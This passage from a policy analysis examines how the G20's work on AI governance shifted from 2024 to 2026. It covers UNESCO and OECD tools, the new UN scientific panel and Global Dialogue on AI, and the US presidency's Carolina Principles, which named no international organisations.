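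In November the G20 leaders met in Johannesburg, at a summit that the United States boycotted. In the AI section of their declaration, they reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles but did not mention the UNESCO Recommendation. They mentioned two new projects, but used different verbs for them than the task force had.

| Document or project | Who prepared it | Ministers or task force | Leaders in Johannesburg, AI section |
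|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on enabling resources for AI, 2024 | Brazilian presidency with UNESCO | Welcomed | Not mentioned |
| Readiness toolkit, 2024 | Brazil's science ministry, UNESCO and NIC.br | "Presented" by the presidency | Not mentioned |
| Data governance toolkit, 2025 | UNESCO | Noted | Not mentioned |
| AI for Africa Initiative, 2025 | African Union with the South African presidency | Acknowledged | Welcomed |
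| Technology Policy Assistance Facility, 2025 | UNESCO | Welcomed | Noted |

The AI for Africa Initiative is a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. Its stated aims include better access to computing power, training, data and infrastructure in African countries. South Africa's foreign ministry gave the initiative's targets in a list of achievements, *Successes of South Africa's G20 Presidency (Highlights)* (G20 Research Group, 2025). They include training for 15,000 civil servants, 5,000 judicial staff, and 2,000 teachers and students, as well as an incubator supporting 1,500 researchers. The figures for civil servants and judicial staff are UNESCO's own plans, which Capital Ethiopia's *AI in Africa* (2025) reported when UNESCO announced them. It is unclear how many people UNESCO has trained since.

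The leaders committed no money to the initiative. They encouraged "voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources" without naming an amount or donor. A USD 100 million Digital Inclusion Fund for African start-ups, announced around the same time, is a separate project of the B20 business group. When iAfrica reported on the fund, its organisers were still seeking anchor commitments and were not taking applications.

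UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility is meant to help governments draw up national AI plans, using research and other countries' experience. It covers five policy areas, from infrastructure to innovation. In *3rd meeting G20 Task Force*, Mondli Gungubele, then South Africa's deputy communications minister, presented it as a support mechanism for G20 countries, particularly those in the global South. The South Centre (2025), a think tank set up by developing countries, welcomed the facility. G20 leaders only noted that it existed, although iAfrica reported that they had "backed" it. They gave it no budget, and there is little public evidence of which governments have used it.

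UNESCO gained influence on the G20 by doing more of the training, policy advice and data work in 2025 than in 2024. But its ethics standard, which has a claim to near-universal support, lost influence. Ministers had earlier reaffirmed it, while in 2025 it received only a mention in a chair's statement.

### How members rated the digital work

In its 2025 review, the South African G20 Presidency reported that 95% of members rated the group's work on digitalisation and innovation as effective or somewhat effective, compared with 90% for health and 70% for trade. One of the 20 members that replied rated the digital work somewhat ineffective.

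The 95% result is weaker than it looks because members were assessing their own work, and the five possible answers included three favourable ones, two unfavourable ones and no neutral option. One of the favourable answers was "overall effective but renewed commitment required", so a fairly critical member could still count towards the 95%. The question ranged from broadband to digital identity and did not cover AI separately. The survey ran from 9 May to 16 June 2025, before South Africa's AI task force had finished. In the same survey, 75% of members thought the G20's overall effectiveness had declined, and only 30% considered temporary task forces effective. Several members wanted them used only in exceptional circumstances.

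Members were positive about international organisations, and 70 per cent found the organisations' introductory presentations helpful. More than a dozen organisations now regularly attend summits and ministerial meetings. Nearly all members wanted to keep a core group: the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board, the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the UN and the World Trade Organization. UNESCO is not named, although the International Labour Organization, another UN agency, is. Presidencies could invite other specialised bodies when their priorities called for it.

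40% of members thought presidencies could improve how they invite organisations, and some wanted to admit only those with established expertise on the subject under discussion. UNESCO could meet that requirement on AI ethics, but its place would still depend on the country holding the presidency each year. The OECD's position is more secure, whatever that country's view of its AI principles.

### Whether the OECD and UNESCO tools overlap

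Besides UNESCO's assessment and the G20 and G7 toolkits, governments now have several other guides to AI policy. The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, issued under GPAI, gives them examples of how others have put principles into practice. The Digital Cooperation Organisation (DCO), an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, launched another guide, on AI readiness, at the G20 ministers' meeting in Cape Town, as Cyprus Mail reported in *DCO unveils AI-REAL toolkit at G20 to advance responsible AI adoption* (2025).

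The main argument against this variety is that it takes up officials' time. Between December 2023 and September 2024, Brazil's officials had to deal with four exercises that covered national AI policy: the OECD's five-year review, its regular policy survey, UNESCO's assessment and their own G20 questionnaire. Different categories also make it harder to compare countries or to see whether one has improved. Gungubele seems to have had a similar worry when he urged the 2025 task force to ensure consistent language and coherent AI policy across the G20's work.

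One argument for keeping separate tools is that UNESCO and the OECD reach different countries and ask different questions. India, Indonesia and South Africa all began or completed a UNESCO assessment without adhering to the OECD Recommendation. UNESCO examines culture, gender and the environment in more depth, while the OECD is stronger on policy examples and economic data. They also cooperate. Brazil's team used OECD statistics to check answers to a questionnaire based on UNESCO's, the two organisations wrote the G7 toolkit together, and the OECD (2026) lists the UNESCO Recommendation in its policy database.

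The second argument is stronger for countries that the OECD reaches only partly or not at all than for Brazil, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which adhere to the OECD text and have also taken up UNESCO's assessment. A shared questionnaire would probably save these four countries work without losing much information, since each organisation could still add its own questions and write its own report. Brazil's 2024 toolkit came close to this by combining UNESCO's questions with OECD data.

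## The UN's AI bodies and the United States presidency of the G20, 2024 to 2026

While UNESCO was working with Brazil and South Africa, the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, was setting up two AI bodies. The United States voted against the membership of one of them in February 2026. By then it held the G20 presidency, and it has run the G20's AI work in 2026 with no visible role for the OECD, UNESCO or the UN.

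### A scientific panel and a dialogue

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed an advisory body of 39 people from governments, companies and universities. For their final report, in September 2024, they looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including GPAI and the OECD and G20 principles. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. The advisers proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both open to all UN member states.

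The General Assembly took up both ideas on 22 September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. On 26 August 2025 it adopted, without a vote, the detailed terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Once a year the panel summarises existing research on AI's capabilities, risks and effects. Military uses are outside its remit.

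The panel's reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. For example, the panel could summarise the evidence on whether automated lending treats some applicants unfairly, but it could not tell a government to ban the practice. It also has no power to make a bank or an AI company hand over data. Governments discuss the panel's findings with companies, researchers and civil society at the Global Dialogue. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

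The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States was the only G20 country to vote against it, joined by Paraguay, while China, Russia and the main European members voted in favour. The US delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can only summarise research, so the objection makes more sense as a worry that a shared account of the risks could become the basis for shared rules.

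The OECD had more to lose from a UN panel than most organisations, because it already collected AI policies and evidence. Even so, on the day the Assembly adopted the Compact, the OECD and the UN announced that they would work together on regular, evidence-based assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. The partnership combines the OECD's data and expert network with the UN's wider membership.

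G20 leaders supported the UN's role at that point but did not put it in charge. In Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, they recognised its part in promoting international cooperation on AI, alongside other existing forums.

### A smaller G20

The United States took over the presidency on 1 December 2025. The US State Department promised in *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) to return the group to its "core mission of driving economic growth and prosperity". Under South Africa's preceding presidency, the G20 had three task forces and 13 engagement groups alongside its working groups, according to Devex, a development news site. Engagement groups bring in outside interests such as business and civil society. The United States cut the working groups to four: trade, growth and deregulation, energy, and innovation.

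The innovation group now handles AI. According to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*, it is meant to find policy principles that promote AI and other emerging technologies, and to foster "sovereign policy frameworks". The US presidency recognises only the B20 as an engagement group. The think-tank group, which supported Brazil's 2024 seminar on AI, continues informally, but the US has assigned no official to receive its recommendations.

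US officials also kept South Africa out of the first sherpa meeting and refused its finance delegation accreditation for the April meeting in Washington, although the delegation was already in the city for IMF and World Bank meetings. South Africa's finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, called 2026 "a holiday from the G20". France objected that South Africa was a full member. The G20 has no charter that would allow a host to expel a member or prevent it from refusing a delegation accreditation.

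South Africa's exclusion left the G20 without the government that had run the 2025 task force on AI and had started the AI for Africa Initiative with the African Union. The African Union keeps its own seat, so the initiative still has a sponsor in the G20.

### What Washington asked for and what ministers signed

The innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Just before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that Washington would urge members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, thought this approach was effective because it was procedural. In Stan's view, the United States only wanted to stop others from creating institutions that could write rules, and was not offering rules of its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended, and Elon Musk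 joined by video.

The result was nearly the opposite of what Stan expected. Neither the G20 innovation statement nor the Carolina Principles contains a promise not to create oversight bodies, and the principles describe in some detail how Washington would like governments to regulate.

The G20's Carolina Principles cover a technology from research through testing to everyday use. At the research stage, governments should fund basic science and cut paperwork for grants. At the testing stage, they should offer regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a regulator suspends some of its rules. Once a technology is in use, they should apply their existing laws for each sector and write new ones only to fill gaps. They should also consider the losses from adopting a technology late or not at all.

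This means the existing banking regulator would normally still oversee the bank that uses AI to decide on loans. A government would write a new rule only if lending law could not handle some novel feature of the system. The Carolina Principles contain no provision for the notice and explanation that the bank should give a rejected applicant under the 2019 principles.

The two lists do not contradict each other, because the Carolina Principles are for governments. They correspond to Section 2 of the 2019 text, which ministers had only noted. In 2026 ministers said they "support" the Carolina Principles, a firmer endorsement than they gave the OECD's advice to governments.

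The ministers in Chapel Hill only acknowledged the 2019 principles, which leaders had reaffirmed in Johannesburg. They did not mention the UNESCO Recommendation, which ministers had reaffirmed in 2024, when a previous US administration took part.

### The sentence on sovereignty

In both Chapel Hill documents, ministers use the same sentence to call on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions".

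Under the second half of the sentence, a government can still attend the UN's Global Dialogue or support the scientific panel, since the Dialogue is a discussion and the panel only informs it. "Discussions" is a weaker word than "agreements" or "institutions", which ministers could have used instead. The sentence neither supports the UN bodies nor forbids them, which is probably why both the United States and China could accept it.

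Elsewhere, the ministers of 2026 promote voluntary international cooperation, the sharing of good practice and the use of international standards, but they do not say where this should happen and name no international organisation. The matching recommendation in the 2019 text named the OECD.

The ministers did name other partners. Under an "AI Prosperity Compact", members will train workers through voluntary partnerships with companies, schools, universities and research institutes. In the two previous years, UNESCO had supplied much of the G20's work on AI skills and capacity. The ministers said the Carolina Principles drew on lessons from older technologies, and they credited no organisation's draft or report. OECD staff may have given informal advice, as they have for many presidencies, but there is no public sign of it.

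The US Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, calling consensus in the G20 "no small feat". The consensus covered only the ministers who attended, and both documents open with "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which leaves out South Africa. The ministers also qualified many of their commitments with "where appropriate" or with respect for "applicable legal frameworks", so a member with strict AI laws could sign without changing them.

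### The same week in Asheville

Finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, in the same state, on 31 August and 1 September. They treated international organisations very differently. The G20 (2026) chair's statement lists the OECD, the IMF, the World Bank and two financial standard-setters as participants and assigns tasks to most of them.

| | Finance ministers, Asheville | Innovation ministers, Chapel Hill |
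|---|---|---|
| Form of agreement | Chair's statement; China objected to four paragraphs | Consensus statement |
| International organisations named | OECD, IMF, World Bank, Financial Stability Board and others | None |
| Work expected from the OECD | Interim report on tax and business dynamism by the end of 2026; further analysis of obstacles to growth | None |
| Work expected on AI | Financial Stability Board paper on responsible adoption of AI | Members' own pilots in public services |
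| Partners outside government | Private sector, international organisations | Companies, educational and research institutions |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) monitors risks to the world's financial system. Its chair told the finance ministers that week that cyber attacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability, as Stan reports. So the finance ministers' half of the G20 was waiting for guidance on AI from an international body, while the other half wrote about AI without naming any such body.

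The contrast makes it hard to explain Chapel Hill by a general American dislike of the OECD. China's objections in Asheville don't explain it either, because they concerned energy shipping, trade imbalances and debt, not the OECD's tax work or the FSB's AI paper. The United States seems willing to use international organisations for economic analysis it wants, and to leave them out where their work might lead to common rules for AI companies. The finance track's ministers also have a habit of working with the IMF and the World Bank that is much older than the G20's work on AI.

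The OECD still writes on AI for other groups of governments, including the G7, to which the United States also belongs. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, France, which holds the G7 presidency in 2026, asked the OECD for a discussion paper on AI openness. Openness here means how freely people can obtain models and the material behind them.

### Who is going to Miami

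Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, expects 34 countries at the summit, including 12 to 14 observers, according to Reuters' *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). Poland has a more prominent role than the other guests, which include Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore and Spain. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reported that South Africa was missing from the list at the end of October.

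The heads of the IMF and the World Bank have not received invitations to the G20's Miami summit. Kristalina Georgieva of the IMF had attended every G20 summit since she took office in 2019. The UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, confirmed on 3 December that the UN had not received an invitation either and said it would attend if the United States asked, according to Xinhua's *联合国称未收到出席二十国集团迈阿密峰会邀请* (2026).

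The reports do not name the OECD, so whether it was invited to the summit has to be inferred. Yicai's *美仍未邀联合国出席G20峰会* (2026), relaying Chinese state television, quotes the White House as saying that it had invited no leader of any international organisation. Xinhua attributes nearly the same words to unnamed sources. If the statement is accurate, the OECD's secretary-general and UNESCO's director-general had not been invited either.

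Knowledge partners do their work in the months before a summit, when officials are drafting, and the OECD was present in Asheville. An organisation's absence from the summit itself therefore matters less than it might seem. But on AI, the organisations had already lost their visible role by September.

The leaders' declaration was also getting shorter. Sherpas met in Washington at the end of June to draft it. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites two anonymous delegates who said the United States had pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender. Both were speaking anonymously and were plainly annoyed, so their account gives only one side.

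### The American case

Most members thought that the G20 had become less effective, according to South Africa's 2025 survey, which gives some support to Washington's complaint about mission creep. The Trump administration also accuses the IMF and the World Bank of straying into areas such as climate change, according to Geo News' *US not inviting IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026).

But members did not ask for this remedy. In the same survey, nearly all wanted to keep the OECD, the UN and the IMF involved, yet the White House has reportedly invited none of the three organisations' leaders. The presidency has also gone beyond its own short agenda. The G20 Research Group's *Road to the 2026 Miami Summit* (2026) lists a ministerial meeting on Ebola and a trade ministers' statement on forced labour.

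The sovereignty argument extends well beyond the G20. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency* quotes the US National Security Strategy on the "sovereignty-sapping intrusions" of multilateral institutions. In January 2026 President Trump withdrew the United States from 66 international organisations. The State Department had separately announced the country's departure from UNESCO in July 2025, objecting to UNESCO's support for the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine as a member.

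Sovereignty is a weak argument against the existing AI texts, since none of them is binding. It is a stronger argument against what those texts may lead to, because governments do turn voluntary language, such as the OECD's definition of an AI system, into law or official guidance.

The third argument is that early or badly designed rules hold back useful technology. The Carolina Principles reasonably advise governments to weigh the drawbacks of delay. But they treat regulation mostly as a domestic matter. AI services cross borders, and a company that sells in 20 countries may prefer one common standard to 20 national ones.

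### China, Canada and Europe

China offered the clearest alternative to the approach in the ministers' texts, which is to have voluntary standards led by industry and let consumers choose the best models through free competition. China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, said in Chapel Hill that the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards, and repeated Xi Jinping's call for a global governance framework with broad consensus, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

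China signed those texts anyway. It lost little by doing so, because it defends national sovereignty at least as firmly as the United States does, and the reference to international discussions leaves room for the UN. China's preference for the UN is also convenient, because it can vote in the General Assembly but not in the OECD.

According to Stan, Canada signalled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The words "secure and trustworthy" recur throughout the final statement. This may partly reflect the influence of Canada and like-minded members, though "trustworthy" was already a standard term in the OECD's work.

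The Europeans responded mainly by relying on their existing laws. The EU's AI Act is in force, and the ministers' references to "risk-based approaches" and applicable legal frameworks do not change it. The EU had also already created its own oversight bodies when the United States asked for no new ones.

Britain takes over the presidency after the Miami summit and has privately indicated that it will invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to its own summit in Manchester in November 2027. AI will be on the agenda too, judging by the title of British prime minister Andy Burnham's article "Artificial intelligence, climate and the 2027 G20 agenda" in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026).
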